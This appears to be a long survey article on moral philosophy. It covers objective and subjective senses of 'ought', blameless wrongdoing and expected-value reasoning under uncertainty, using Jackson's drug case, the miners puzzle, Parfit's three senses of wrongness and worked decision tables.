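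Chappell doubts that a conscientious person is ultimately concerned with wrongness. His first argument, that people don't usually think of wrongness as a matter of degree, is not very convincing, since people regard murder as a graver wrong than theft. His second argument is better. Suppose someone will later be able to help a lot, help a little or do nothing, and will probably choose, wrongly, to help a little. She then learns that, through no fault of her own, both ways of helping may become unavailable, in which case doing nothing will be permissible. If her ultimate aim were to avoid wrongdoing, she should welcome the news. Chappell thinks a conscientious person would regret it, because she ultimately cares about how good her options are.

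A consequentialist can accept this argument and still say that Jill prescribes B because she cares what happens to John and B gives him the best prospects. But this explanation no longer relies on wrongness, so it doesn't support the claim that prescribing B is wrong. Chappell suspects that the two sides have little left to argue about, since both can agree that what ultimately matters is objective and that the evidence determines what it is sensible to do.

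### The reckless doctor who picks the cure

Suppose another doctor in Jill's position prescribes A because he can't be bothered to think about it, and A happens to cure the patient. On the actual-consequence view he did the right thing, yet he is plainly to blame. Chevarie-Cossette argues that an act can't be both right and blameworthy, because people are blameworthy for an act only if they ought not to have done it.

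Chevarie-Cossette defends the principle partly by pointing out how strange it sounds to deny it. In one example, Carl tells Dorothea that it was not his responsibility to help her, and she answers that she blames him even though he did everything he had to do. Chevarie-Cossette also appeals to the difference between justifications and excuses. People who show that their act was justified have normally answered the charge against them. If right acts could be blameworthy, a justification would not be enough, and they would also need an excuse.

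Dorothea's answer does sound strange, but that may be because nothing in the story suggests luck. It isn't strange to tell the reckless doctor, "You gave him the right drug, but for all you knew it would kill him, and I blame you for that." People who answer a charge usually knew roughly what they were doing, so those who acted rightly are usually blameless too. That would explain why a justification is normally a good defence, even if it isn't always a sufficient one.

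Another reply is to accept the principle and say that the doctor is blameworthy for something other than prescribing A. Chevarie-Cossette replies this way about Isidore, who amputates a gangrenous leg, as he ought to, but does so for sadistic pleasure. He thinks Isidore is to blame for manifesting sadism and not for the amputation. Similarly, the doctor could be to blame for being careless with his patient's life. But if carelessness is something the doctor *did*, a defender of actual consequences has no reason to call it wrong, since it led to the best result. The defender does better to say that the doctor is blameworthy for what he is like. Chevarie-Cossette allows that people can perhaps be blameworthy in this way, and his principle applies only to conduct.

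The principle is controversial even among those who reject objectivism. Zimmerman, who judges acts by the agent's evidence, thinks that people can be blameworthy for doing what they ought to do if they falsely believe it is wrong. Chevarie-Cossette replies that Huckleberry Finn believes he does wrong by not returning Jim to slavery, yet deserves no blame for it. Huck seems a clear counterexample to Zimmerman's claim, but the dispute shows that defenders of actual consequences did not invent the distinction between blame and wrongdoing to save their view.

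### Does expected value determine who is blameless?

A defender of actual consequences could say that actual value determines which acts are right, while expected value determines which are blameless. Mark Timmons suggests that a person who maximises expected utility may do what is objectively wrong without being blameworthy. Feldman states this as a principle: an agent is blameless in performing an act if and only if no alternative has higher expected utility on the evidence available to the agent. He then rejects the principle with an argument about two more doctors.

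One doctor has been drinking too much lately. He looks up two treatments in his manuals and tries to calculate their expected utilities, but keeps making mistakes. In frustration, he reaches into a drawer of free samples and gives the patient the first bottle he finds. By luck, it is the treatment with the higher expected utility on the evidence in his manuals. The principle implies that he is blameless, but he is obviously blameworthy.

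The other doctor looks everything up carefully and checks his calculations twice. But a burst of solar radiation affects his calculator, so treatment A appears to have higher expected utility than treatment B, although B's is higher. He prescribes A, and it cures the patient with no side effects. He is blameless, but the principle implies that he isn't, because he did not maximise expected utility.

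An obvious repair is to say that agents are blameless if and only if they *believe* that no alternative has higher expected utility. This gives the right verdict on the doctor with the faulty calculator, but Feldman thinks it fails in other cases. A young man from a strict religious background asks his rabbi about a minor matter of observance and follows the advice. He has never heard of expected utility, so he has no beliefs about it, and the revised principle wrongly implies that he is not blameless. Another man knows that he is bad at these calculations, but he considers only a fraction of the possible outcomes and ignores wise advisers who warn that his plan is too risky. He sincerely believes that the plan maximises expected utility, so the principle implies that he is blameless. His belief happens to be true, but the results are horrible and he deserves blame for them.

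Feldman concludes that no single procedure keeps people blameless. Sometimes they should ask an expert, and when little is at stake they may as well toss a coin. Occasionally they should calculate, as when a doctor has good statistics on a few treatments and plenty of time.

These cases show that the neat division fails, but they also help the defender of actual consequences. The drunk doctor gives the treatment his evidence supports, so his act is right if expected value is the standard of rightness, yet he is to blame. His case raises the same problem for the evidence-relative view that the reckless doctor who picks the cure raises for the actual-consequence view. Both views have to distinguish what a person does from how the person came to do it. The fact that Moore separates right from blameless is therefore not in itself an objection to his view, although he needs the separation much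 more often than his opponents do.

### Doing and trying

Some philosophers would rather say that Jill ought, in some sense, to prescribe B than excuse her for doing it. *A Consequentialist Distinction between What We Ought to Do and Ought to Try* proposes a compromise in which people ought to *do* what maximises actual value but ought to *try* to do what maximises expected value. If A is the cure, Jill ought to prescribe A, and she also ought to try to prescribe B. The article claims that consequentialists can consistently accept both, even when they know, as in Jill's case, that trying to maximise expected value will probably not maximise actual value.

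The compromise gives Jill an "ought" that she can act on, but she can't do both things it requires, which are to prescribe A and to try to prescribe B. Writing a prescription is easy, so if she tries to prescribe B she will succeed, and she will not have prescribed A. Trying also has consequences, and since trying to prescribe A would have cured John completely, the actual-consequence view seems to imply that Jill ought to have tried to prescribe A. A defender of the compromise therefore needs a reason to judge attempts by expected value and everything else by actual value. One possible reason is that agents need an "ought" they can follow, but this is very close to Jackson's demand for guidance, which defenders of actual consequences usually resist. It also comes close to saying that "ought" has two senses.

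### Duties not to be reckless

In 2021, Davide Fassio proposed that objectivists should agree that Jill ought to prescribe B. He defines objectivism as the view that any fact can help determine what someone ought to do, whether or not the agent has access to it. Jill's ignorance is one such fact, and it makes prescribing A or C reckless. Her duty not to be reckless with John's life can outweigh the reasons to give him the drug that would cure him. Fassio thinks recklessness depends partly on what happens in similar situations. Doctors who choose at random between a cure and a poison will kill some of their patients, even if this patient would have been safe.

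Chevarie-Cossette agrees that objectivists need duties of this kind. An act is reckless only because the agent is ignorant of something, so a theory that disregards ignorance can't account for a duty not to be reckless or a journalist's duty to double-check sources. Judith Jarvis Thomson, a leading objectivist, eventually restricted the relevant facts to those that some human being could know. On her revised view, it is wrong to play Russian roulette for money even if nobody gets hurt, because nobody could have known that the chamber was empty. But as Kiesewetter points out, the revision doesn't help Jill if somebody else knows which drug is the cure. Daniele Bruno's *Risk, Recklessness, and Objectivism* (2026) is a recent contribution to the debate.

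Chevarie-Cossette's main objection to Fassio uses two parents whose children have the same disease. Eliot's evidence indicates that only Traditional Hospital can cure it. In fact only Modern Hospital can, and there isn't time to visit both before his child suffers horribly. Fassio can say that Eliot ought to go to Traditional, because it would be reckless to defy his evidence. Kathrin has the same evidence, but unknown to her, her child will die without treatment at Modern. If unknown facts count, the threat of death could outweigh the duty not to be reckless, so that Kathrin ought to go to Modern. Chevarie-Cossette finds it implausible that the two parents ought to do different things. He also doubts that it makes sense to weigh the vice of recklessness against pain or death.

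Fassio could accept the difference between the parents, since objectivists already believe that unknown facts can change what people ought to do. But then Kathrin would act wrongly by going to Traditional, though she would surely be blameless. So his proposal would make blameless wrongdoing less common without eliminating it.

Consequentialists who judge acts by their actual results will find the proposal harder to adopt. On their view, recklessness can make an act wrong only by making the outcome worse, so they would have to count taking the risk as bad in itself. If A is the cure, then on Feldman's values the gamble would have to be bad enough to cancel A's advantage of 25 over B. In the miners case, blocking the right shaft saves one more life than blocking neither, so gambling would have to be bad enough to outweigh a death. But if Jill were 95 per cent sure that A was the cure, prescribing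 it would be sensible, so the penalty for gambling would have to be smaller than 25. A penalty that varied with the risks in this way would reintroduce expected value into the account of which outcomes are good.

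## Are there two correct answers, one for each sense of 'ought'?

Suppose again that drug A is the cure. A defender of actual consequences says that Jill ought to prescribe A, and Jackson says that she ought to prescribe B. Perhaps both are right. "Ought" may have an objective sense, which refers to the act that is in fact best, and a subjective sense, which refers to the act that is sensible given the agent's evidence or beliefs. If so, the two sides are using "ought" in different senses and do not disagree.

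In *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) gave a separate answer for each sense of "ought". He called an act objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do knowing all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what he has reason to believe. For an act consequentialist, these are the acts with the highest actual value and the highest expected value, respectively. Critics had mocked utilitarians for claiming that Hitler's parents acted wrongly by having a child. Parfit replied that the claim seems absurd only because people hear it as blaming the parents. He took it to mean that having the child would have been wrong if they had known what would follow.

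### Parfit's three senses

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit divided the subjective sense in two, because people don't always believe what their evidence supports. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* quotes his definitions. An act is:

- wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts;
- wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true;
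- wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent's beliefs about the facts were true.

*Parfit on Moral Concepts* (2011) summarises six cases that Parfit uses to separate the senses of 'ought'. In each, a doctor gives a patient a treatment.

| Case | The doctor believes it will | The evidence suggests it will | In fact it | Senses in which the act is wrong |
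|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Save | Kill | Kills | Evidence-relative, fact-relative |
| 2 | Kill | Save | Saves | Belief-relative |
| 3 | Save | Kill | Saves | Evidence-relative |
| 4 | Kill | Save | Kills | Belief-relative, fact-relative |
| 5 | Save | Save | Kills | Fact-relative |
| 6 | Kill | Kill | Saves | Belief-relative, evidence-relative |

The three senses can disagree only in these ways. Parfit connects blame with the belief-relative sense, so the doctors in cases 2, 4 and 6 are to blame. According to the summary, he also favours the view that luck makes no difference to blame. On that view, the doctor in case 2, who tries to kill his patient and accidentally saves him, is as blameworthy as the doctor in case 4, who succeeds.

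The definitions don't fit Jill, who is not among the six doctors. Her beliefs are true and her evidence isn't misleading, but she doesn't know enough. Kiesewetter (2012), in *A Dilemma for Parfit’s Conception of Normativity*, makes this objection with the miners case. The rescuers' beliefs are all true, and the facts require them to block the shaft the miners are in. A definition based on what the facts would require if the rescuers' beliefs were true therefore can't explain why they ought to block neither shaft. Parfit's 1988 account avoids the problem for act consequentialists, because an expected-value calculation accounts for an agent's ignorance as well as her mistakes.

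It may not be necessary to split "wrong" into several senses. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine considers a single sense that people apply relative to different information: all the facts, the agent's beliefs or her evidence. The article gives up on this idea because it can't make sense of what someone ought to do "given only" certain information. For example, no world contains only the fact that a child is drowning in front of someone, and a further fact, such as that two more children are drowning behind her, could change what she ought to do. This objection has less force against expected value. Jill's evidence leaves open whether A or C is the cure, rather than describing a world in which neither is, and a probability for each possibility is enough to work out what she ought to do given that evidence.

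### What the two senses are for

In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?*, Chappell gives each "ought" a different role. The objective "ought" identifies the best decision, the one an ideal observer would advise and hope for. The subjective "ought" identifies the wisest decision given the agent's evidence, and anyone who departs from it has in some way failed as an agent. If Jill prescribes B, an observer who knows that A is the cure will be sorry for John but find no fault with Jill's judgment. If she gambles on A, the observer will be relieved but think badly of her. Chappell sees little use for still more subjective senses, based on instructions that any agent could follow infallibly, because he thinks they risk becoming trivial.

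This division of labour seems reasonable, but two answers may not satisfy Jill, who wants to know which drug to prescribe. If someone tells her that she subjectively ought to prescribe B but objectively ought to prescribe one of the others, she still has to ask which "ought" to act on.

Graham rejects what he calls the sense-splitting reply for a similar reason. He thinks a morally conscientious person who asks what it would be wrong to do is asking one unambiguous question, about the same wrongness that Kantians and utilitarians give rival accounts of. Objectivists and their opponents disagree about whether this wrongness depends on the facts or on the agent's perspective, so their dispute is real.

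Chappell answers that the dispute between Kantians and utilitarians seems to have nothing to do with this one. He also thinks the conscientious person's question means something like "What should I do relative to the relevant evidence?", and he doubts that it is about any fixed property. In his view, people with different information treat different evidence as relevant. Suppose a colleague's test makes her 95 per cent sure that A is the cure, but a pharmacist knows that it is C. Jill's answer is B, the colleague's is A and the pharmacist's is C. On Chappell's account, no further fact determines whose evidence is relevant, so the correct answer varies with the person assessing it.

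A defender of two senses can also give Graham a simpler reply, agreeing that Jill is asking a single question and saying that it is the subjective one. Parfit held that people deciding what to do should aim at subjective rightness, and that this is what "right" means in most contexts. But this reply favors the evidence-relative view. It makes that view correct about the question that Jackson and Zimmerman cared about, and makes Moore's correct about a question that Jill can ignore while she is choosing.

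Kiesewetter argues that Parfit's general theory of reasons makes it hard for him to make this concession. Parfit holds that claims about what matters involve reasons, and that facts, not beliefs, provide reasons. Suppose someone believes she must run from a poisonous snake to save her life, when in fact she must stand still. According to Parfit, she ought rationally to run, but she has no reason to. Kiesewetter asks why this "ought" should matter to her. Parfit can say she has an apparent reason to run, meaning a reason she would have if her beliefs were true. But she would also have reasons if a stranger's beliefs were true, and she can ignore those.

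Perhaps Jill's evidence gives her a real reason to prescribe B, because either of the other drugs might kill John. That seems right, but accepting it means giving up Parfit's claim that the subjective "ought" need not involve any reasons. It also makes it harder to see why a fact Jill can't know should give rise to a separate "ought".

### The new miners puzzle

In *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, Muñoz and Spencer argue against the plausible view that people should follow the objective "ought" at least when they know what it requires. In their version of the miners case, all 100 miners are in shaft A, and blocking neither shaft would cost ten lives. As before, the rescuer can't tell which shaft the miners are in and subjectively ought to block neither.

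The original case already shows that people sometimes subjectively ought to do what they know they objectively ought not to do. Muñoz and Spencer consider a more modest principle, which they call Positive Link: if people know that they objectively ought to do something, they subjectively ought to do it. This principle runs into trouble with upward monotonicity, the principle that if someone ought to do one thing, and doing it entails doing another, then they ought to do the other thing too. Someone who ought to go to Paris, for example, ought to go to France. The puzzle is as follows:

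1. The rescuer objectively ought to block A or objectively ought to block B, depending on where the miners are.
2. Blocking A entails blocking a shaft, and so does blocking B.
3. By monotonicity, she objectively ought to block a shaft.
4. She can work this out, so she knows it.
5. By Positive Link, she subjectively ought to block a shaft.

The conclusion is false, because blocking a shaft carries an even chance of drowning all the miners. Her ignorance of their location doesn't explain why the argument fails, since steps 1 to 3 hold wherever the miners are.

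Muñoz and Spencer keep monotonicity and reject Positive Link. On the standard account of what "ought" means, people ought to do something if they do it in all the best relevant possible worlds. If the rescuer blocks A in all those worlds, she blocks a shaft in all of them, so monotonicity follows. Ordinary speech also supports monotonicity, since it would be contradictory to tell a guest that he doesn't have to wear a tie or scarf but does have to wear a tie.

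Some examples seem to count against monotonicity. If someone ought to post a letter, it sounds odd to conclude that they ought to post it or burn it. Muñoz and Spencer point out that it may sound odd only because the conclusion suggests a free choice between the two. In a harder case, from Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. But if he accepts, he will never write it, which is worse than declining, so it seems he ought not to accept. Muñoz and Spencer reply that a rescuer with full knowledge would have no such problem, and that full knowledge is what matters for the objective "ought".

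### Chappell's reply

Chappell rejects monotonicity instead. He argues that whether the rescuer objectively ought to block a shaft depends on what would happen if she did. If she would choose B, blocking a shaft would kill all 100 miners, so she objectively ought not to block one. Step 3 therefore fails, because it doesn't follow from the fact that she ought to block a particular shaft that she ought to block a shaft. She also doesn't know whether she would choose the right shaft, so Positive Link does not require her to gamble.

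Muñoz and Spencer suggest that an omniscient adviser would tell the rescuer to block A, thereby advising her to block a shaft. Chappell objects that naming the shaft changes what she would do. If she were going to choose B and asked only whether to block a shaft, the adviser, if benevolent, would have to answer no. He objects similarly to imagining that she knows everything. People who knew everything would have nothing to learn, but it doesn't follow that the rest of us ought not to learn anything.

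Another of Jackson's examples raises a problem for Chappell's reply. It would be best for a man to raise both hands, acceptable to raise neither, and disastrous to raise only the left. The man is evil and plans to raise only the left. He ought to raise both, which he can't do without raising the left, yet on Chappell's view it isn't true that he ought to raise the left. Some philosophers find this absurd, but Chappell accepts it. He points out that if the man raised only his left hand, it would be no comfort that he had done at least one thing he ought to have done.

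Both sides seem to describe legitimate uses of "ought". If it means "have to", monotonicity is hard to deny, because people who have to do something have to do whatever it involves. If it means "would be well advised to", monotonicity fails, since it can be advisable to block shaft A but inadvisable to block a shaft. Chappell thinks the disagreement may be mostly about terminology. His usage has the advantage of keeping the objective "ought" close to good advice.

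### Oughts or values?

Muñoz and Spencer also consider restricting Positive Link to fully specific options, such as blocking A. But this would lose some good guidance. In another rescue case, an avalanche has trapped 100 climbers in one of two caves, and the leader of a rescue team can't tell which. If the team goes to the wrong cave first, 50 climbers will die. Ten more will die on the way down if the team doesn't bring snowmobiles. The leader plainly should send snowmobiles, and she knows she objectively ought to. Yet sending snowmobiles isn't a fully specific option, because she could send them to either cave first.

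The snowmobiles save ten lives whichever cave she chooses, but blocking a shaft is better than blocking neither only if it is the right one. Muñoz and Spencer conclude that people in such cases are guided by knowledge of how good the outcomes would be, not by knowledge of what they objectively ought to do. This is a natural conclusion for consequentialists, who derive what people ought to do from the value of outcomes.

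Muñoz and Spencer give a further example in a footnote to show that comparing values cave by cave isn't always enough. Suppose the leader has found that she picks the wrong cave 90 per cent of the time when she sends snowmobiles, but only half the time when she doesn't. Sending them then leads to 45 expected deaths (0.9 × 50), and leaving them behind to 35 (0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 10). Intuitively, she should leave them behind, although they would save ten lives at either cave.

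### What remains in dispute

If there are two senses, their defenders have to explain how they are related, a problem Dorsey takes up in *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*. Hurka uses Graham's idea of avoiding the risk of grave wrongs to derive subjective rightness from objective rightness. We would then use the subjective sense to deliberate about what is objectively right.

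Advice is harder to assign to one sense. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought that someone who asks her for moral advice wants her to find out the facts, not just what the asker believes. But an adviser who doesn't know where the miners are shouldn't name a shaft at random, and "block a shaft" would be bad advice even from someone who accepts monotonicity and thinks the advice true. Muñoz and Spencer suggest that advisers should recommend, roughly, what is sensible given their own information. Whether this shows that Jill's duties depend on more than her own evidence is a separate question.

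Criticism draws on more than one sense of "ought". The doctor in Parfit's case 1 means well but ignores evidence that his treatment will kill, so a critic can fault his judgment without calling him malicious. The doctor in case 2 has also judged badly, but the main complaint against him is that he was trying to kill someone. The doctor in case 5 has done nothing to criticise, even though his patient died. He may still say afterwards that he should have used a different treatment, and he can be right in the fact-relative sense without admitting fault.

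## Whose evidence and which probabilities should count?

"Maximise expected value" describes a family of theories, because it doesn't specify where the probabilities should come from. In the example of the die under the cup, they could come from the objective chance, the player's evidence or the player's hunch. They could also come from evidence that an agent could get but doesn't yet have. Sometimes the act with the highest expected value is different for each of these four sources.

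### One patient, four doses

Nora, a doctor, is choosing a dose of a drug. Whether her patient will respond to it depends on a genuinely random process in his cells. A larger dose will help him more if he responds and harm him more if he doesn't. Nora is 90 per cent sure, on a hunch, that he will respond. The notes she has read support a probability of only 40 per cent. A report in the hospital library, which she has time to read, would raise that to 70 per cent. But the report is misleading, and the true chance is 10 per cent.

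| Dose | He responds | He doesn't | Expected value at 90% (belief) | At 40% (evidence she has) | At 70% (evidence she could get) | At 10% (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | +30 | −10 | +26 | +6 | +18 | −6 |
| Medium | +60 | −50 | +49 | −6 | +27 | −39 |
| Full | +100 | −200 | +70 | −80 | +10 | −170 |

Nora's belief favours the full dose, her evidence favours the low dose, the evidence she could get by reading the report favours the medium dose, and the true chance favours giving him nothing. Reading the report would move her estimate further from the true chance, so more evidence doesn't always bring an agent closer to the facts.

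Few philosophers would let Nora's hunch determine what she ought to do. Kiesewetter objects that people could then escape a duty by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth, however strong their evidence for it. Zimmerman's objections, which Mason lists, include that people could always discover their duties by introspection and that even Hitler might have acted rightly. His objections apply mainly to a cruder view, on which people ought to do whatever they believe is best. On the belief-relative view, Nora could get the arithmetic wrong and not notice that her own probabilities favour the full dose, so introspection wouldn't always reveal her duty. But a groundless hunch still counts for as much as a well-supported estimate on this view, which is hard to accept when a patient's health depends on it.

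### Chances and credences

Oddie and Menzies (1992), in *An Objectivist's Guide to Subjective Value*, argue that the objective chances should count. They reject actual results as the standard because a doctor might prescribe a drug that will probably kill a patient but happens to cure him. They hold that the doctor acted wrongly because he exposed the patient to an unnecessary risk. As Feldman explains, they define the objective value of an act as its expected value calculated with the objective chances, and they make maximising it the moral agent's "regulative ideal". The rival, subjectivist ideal uses the agent's credences, or degrees of belief. Oddie and Menzies give priority to the chances because rational agents should try to bring their credences into line with them.

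People seldom know the chances, so Oddie and Menzies add a rule for choosing without that knowledge. The agent considers several hypotheses, K₁, K₂ and so on, about what the chances are, and averages the chances according to her credence in each hypothesis. She then uses these averages to calculate what they call the act's K-value:

KV(A) = Σⱼ [Σᵢ Cr(Kᵢ) × Chᵢ(Oⱼ | A)] × V(Oⱼ)

Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.4 that a drug has a 0.9 chance of curing her patient, and a credence of 0.6 that the chance is only 0.2. The mean chance of a cure is (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.48. If a cure is worth +100 and the only other possible outcome, death, is worth −100, the K-value of prescribing the drug is (0.48 × 100) + (0.52 × −100) = −4. If doing nothing has a value of 0, she should do nothing. But if the chance of a cure is in fact 0.9, prescribing the drug has an objective value of 80, so she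 falls well short of the ideal by following the rule.

The rule is closer to subjectivism than it may seem. David Lewis's Principal Principle says, roughly, that people who are certain of an outcome's chance should have a credence in that outcome equal to the chance. In an example from *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, a coin has an off-centre weight and has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses, but someone remains certain that the chance of heads is 50 per cent. Their credence in heads should still be 50 per cent. For agents who follow the principle, an act's K-value is its expected value calculated from their own credences, provided that choosing the act isn't itself evidence about the chances. Unreasonable certainty about the chances, like that of the person with the coin, therefore affects the K-value too.

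The drug case is also a problem for Oddie and Menzies. Which drug will cure John is already settled, so judging by the chances gives the same answer as judging by actual results. They can advise Jill to prescribe B because it has the highest K-value, but, like Moore's defenders, only as an act that she knows falls short of the ideal. They also can't say that a doctor who guesses correctly in Jill's place has exposed John to an objective risk, because the drug was certain to cure him.

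### Uncertainty about what is valuable

The calculations so far assume that the agent knows how good each result would be. Zimmerman's Prospective View drops this assumption and uses each result's probable value on the agent's evidence instead of its actual value. Zimmerman calls the prospectively best option "the best bet regarding the actual values at stake" (quoted in Kiesewetter 2018, *What kind of perspectivism?*).

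For example, suppose a council must choose between building a flood wall, which is certain to be worth 40, and restoring a marsh, which has an 80 per cent chance of success. A failed restoration is worth nothing. A successful one is worth 100 if wild species matter for their own sake and 20 if they don't. The arguments the council has heard on both sides make it 30 per cent likely that they do. If the probable value of a successful restoration is the probability-weighted average, it is (0.3 × 100) + (0.7 × 20) = 44, and the value of attempting it is 0.8 × 44 = 35.2. The council should therefore build the wall. If wild species do matter for their own sake, someone who used the true values would restore the marsh, at an expected value of 0.8 × 100 = 80.

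Dietrich and Jabarian (2021), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, argue that a full theory of decision has to cover both kinds of uncertainty. They point out that being unsure what is valuable formally resembles choosing in John Rawls's original position, where people don't know what their own values will be. The average of 44 makes sense only if the council can compare the value of a marsh on one moral view with its value on the other. Feldman doubts that evidence always supports a particular value for an outcome.

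Zimmerman intends his account to suit every moral theory. On his view, each theory identifies something that matters morally, such as pleasure for utilitarians or universalisable maxims for some Kantians, and he asks which act is best in that respect. Kiesewetter objects that many Kantians don't think acts are right because of the value they realise. If "what matters morally" means only whatever makes acts right, then the view Zimmerman wants to reject, that people ought to do what is actually best in that respect, becomes trivial. Kiesewetter prefers to say that people's duties depend only on the reasons available to them. Consequentialists can accept Zimmerman's account more easily, since they already hold that rightness depends on value.

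### How reasonable does the agent have to be?

Mason defends what she calls moderate objective prospectivism. On this view, the right act depends on the beliefs, probability estimates and understanding of value that a reasonable person would have in the agent's position. A reasonable person is good enough at making such judgments without being exceptional. Mason rejects the stricter standard of a fully rational agent because it is too demanding and such an agent would never get into many of the situations real people face. On her view, Nora ought to give the low dose if a reasonable doctor reading the notes would estimate the probability at 40 per cent.

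Mason admits that her standard can leave people without guidance. In her variation on the drug case, the patient will probably lose a foot if given treatment E, while one of F and G will cure him and the other will kill him. Jill can't tell which one is the cure, but she knows that a more reasonable doctor with the same evidence could. So she knows that E isn't the right treatment on Mason's view, yet she would be reckless to guess between F and G. Mason concludes that we need a further, subjective "ought" for such cases. Any standard that is more demanding than the agent can meet seems to face a Jackson case of this kind.

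Mason rests her view on a judgment about risk rather than on guidance. She thinks Jill should obviously prescribe the safe drug because she shouldn't take a large risk of killing John, and that this shows "risk has found its way into rightness". Goodness belongs to states of affairs, whereas rightness concerns what people should do, and we can take uncertainty into account when we rank acts morally. A theory with no account of goodness might be unable to do this. Suppose someone has an absolute duty to honour her parents and must choose among three attitudes. One would slightly dishonour them. Of the other two, one would honour them and the other would dishonour them terribly, but she can't tell which. Mason thinks an absolutist has no grounds for recommending the slight dishonour as second best, whereas consequentialists do because they rank results. But Graham can also take risk into account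 through his degrees of wrongness, so Mason's argument is unlikely to convince him.

### What does a better-informed adviser know?

On Zimmerman's view, duties depend on the agent's present evidence, which creates a difficulty when somebody else knows more. Suppose Jill has just concluded that she ought to prescribe B, but a colleague who knows that A is the cure tells her that she ought to prescribe A. Jill would naturally say that she had been wrong. Her colleague seems to be telling her what she already ought to do, not giving her a new duty. Thomson used the practice of giving advice to argue that what people ought to do doesn't depend on their own perspective. If it depended on Jill's present evidence, the only good advice her colleague could give would be false.

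In *Multi-Dimensional Consequentialism and Risk*, Andrić and Tanyi (2016) give a more extreme example. Alice has good evidence that she will get six BMWs if she opens the first door and will almost certainly be tortured if she opens the second. The second door actually has seven BMWs behind it. An adviser who knows this would tell her to open the second door, even though doing so has a terrible expected value on her evidence.

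Graham imagines a man who has promised to turn on a light at six o'clock. It is six, but all his evidence suggests that it isn't, and a friend who knows the time tells him he is morally obliged to turn on the light. Graham thinks the friend is right. Mason replies that this begs the question, and that the way people talk supports both sides. In hindsight, it would be equally natural for Jill to say that she did what she ought to have done or that she should have prescribed A.

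Defenders of evidence-relative views still have to explain what the advisers mean. According to Mason, Zimmerman says that the advisers are lying, although they are morally obliged to lie. Mason finds this clumsy and suggests that Jill's colleague means that his evidence supports A. She points out that Jill would ask what his evidence was, rather than contradict him or simply obey. Kiesewetter rejects explanations of this kind because, if the colleague is talking about his evidence and Jill was talking about hers, they don't disagree and she has nothing to take back.

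His own solution is that what Jill ought to do depends on the evidence available to her when she acts, not when someone makes a judgment about it. Her colleague's advice is true when he gives it, partly because in giving it he tells her about A before she writes the prescription.

Kiesewetter accepts that Jill ought to prescribe B if the colleague is out of earshot or if she has good reason to distrust him. But if her distrust is unjustified, she is ignoring available evidence and ought to prescribe A. Strangely, a colleague who knows the cure but refuses to reveal it would be saying something true if he told Jill that she ought to prescribe B. Kiesewetter explains that the remark is misleading because it suggests that the speaker has used the best information he could give her.

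### When should an agent look for more evidence?

If Jill's duty depended on whatever evidence she had when she acted, research would seem pointless as a way of finding out what she ought to do. Destroying evidence might even make the question easier to answer. Kiesewetter therefore revises his view, so that what Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she would have then if, from now on, she looked for evidence as she ought to. Whether she ought to look now depends only on the evidence she has now, so there is no regress.

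Suppose her evidence suggests that she should spend the evening reading medical journals. The journals turn out to contain nothing useful, but a former colleague, whom she has no reason to call, has just discovered that A is the cure. Kiesewetter doesn't think she ought to prescribe A, because she would never learn what the colleague knows by doing everything her evidence recommended. His view has a stranger result if the journals would have revealed the cure but she goes to bed without opening them. That evening, she ought to prescribe A the next day, but by morning, when it is too late to search, she ought to prescribe B. His view also implies that if Nora ought to read the misleading library report, she ought to give the medium dose.

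Expected value can also help determine how much searching is worthwhile. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* discusses a theorem that an informed decision never has a lower expected utility, calculated in advance, than an uninformed one. The theorem doesn't include any loss from getting the information, but the drug case shows how to include it. A test that identified the cure with certainty would raise the expected value of Jill's choice from 75 to 100, so she should use it unless the harm to John from the delay would exceed 25. A test that left her 95 per cent sure which drug was the cure would raise the expected value to 90, so it would be worth 15. One that left her only 80 per cent sure would be worth nothing, because she would prescribe B whatever the result.

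Kiesewetter still has to explain how Jill's colleague helps her by sharing what he knows, since "I ought to prescribe B" would have been true if he had kept quiet. Kiesewetter replies that people who deliberate want more than a true answer about what they ought to do. Jill wants John to recover, and better information makes that more likely. Kiesewetter compares this to belief, where truth is the ideal but the evidence determines what one ought to believe. Someone who cares about the truth, and knows only that a fair coin has landed, shouldn't believe that it landed heads, even if it did.

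This is a plausible account of advice, though accepting it means conceding something to Thomson. The colleague speaks up because A will cure John, and Jill listens because she wants to know what will cure him. So an evidence-relative theory can't explain why evidence is worth having without the objective facts about what is good, even if it doesn't use them to determine what Jill ought to do.

### Why should the average decide?

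Even people who agree about the probabilities and values can disagree about how to combine them. Andrić and Tanyi discuss Martin Peterson's example about climate policy. Policy A is to do nothing, which could lead to catastrophe. Policy B is to spend large sums on reducing the damage. Policy C costs the most but cuts emissions dramatically. The results depend on which of two states, s and t, the world is in. The last three columns of the table give evaluations of each policy, assuming that s has a probability of 0.6.

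| Policy | State s | State t | Expected value | Worst result | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −100 | 20 | −100 | −28 |
| B | −10 | 10 | −2 | −10 | −6.8 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Expected value ranks A first, and maximin ranks C first because its worst result is the least bad. The cautious score, one example of a risk-averse rule, starts with a policy's worst result and adds the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability, so A scores −100 + (0.36 × 200) = −28. Without the squaring, the score would be the expected value. This rule also ranks C first, but its ranking depends on the probabilities. If the probability of s rose to 0.9, A would score 62 and rank first. Maximin would still rank C first even if the probability of a catastrophe were one in a million.

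That seems a good reason to reject maximin as a general rule, but expected value can seem to allow too much risk. If the probability of s were 0.51, A would have an expected value of 2 and C of 1, so expected value would favour taking a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe for an average gain of 1 over C. A defender could reply that anyone who finds this reckless must think the catastrophe is worse than −100. That reply is less convincing when the values are numbers of lives. In the miners case, expected value favours blocking a shaft once the rescuers are more than 90 per cent sure that all ten miners are in it. Under the cautious rule, they would wait until they were almost 95 per cent sure, and someone could follow that rule while valuing every life equally.

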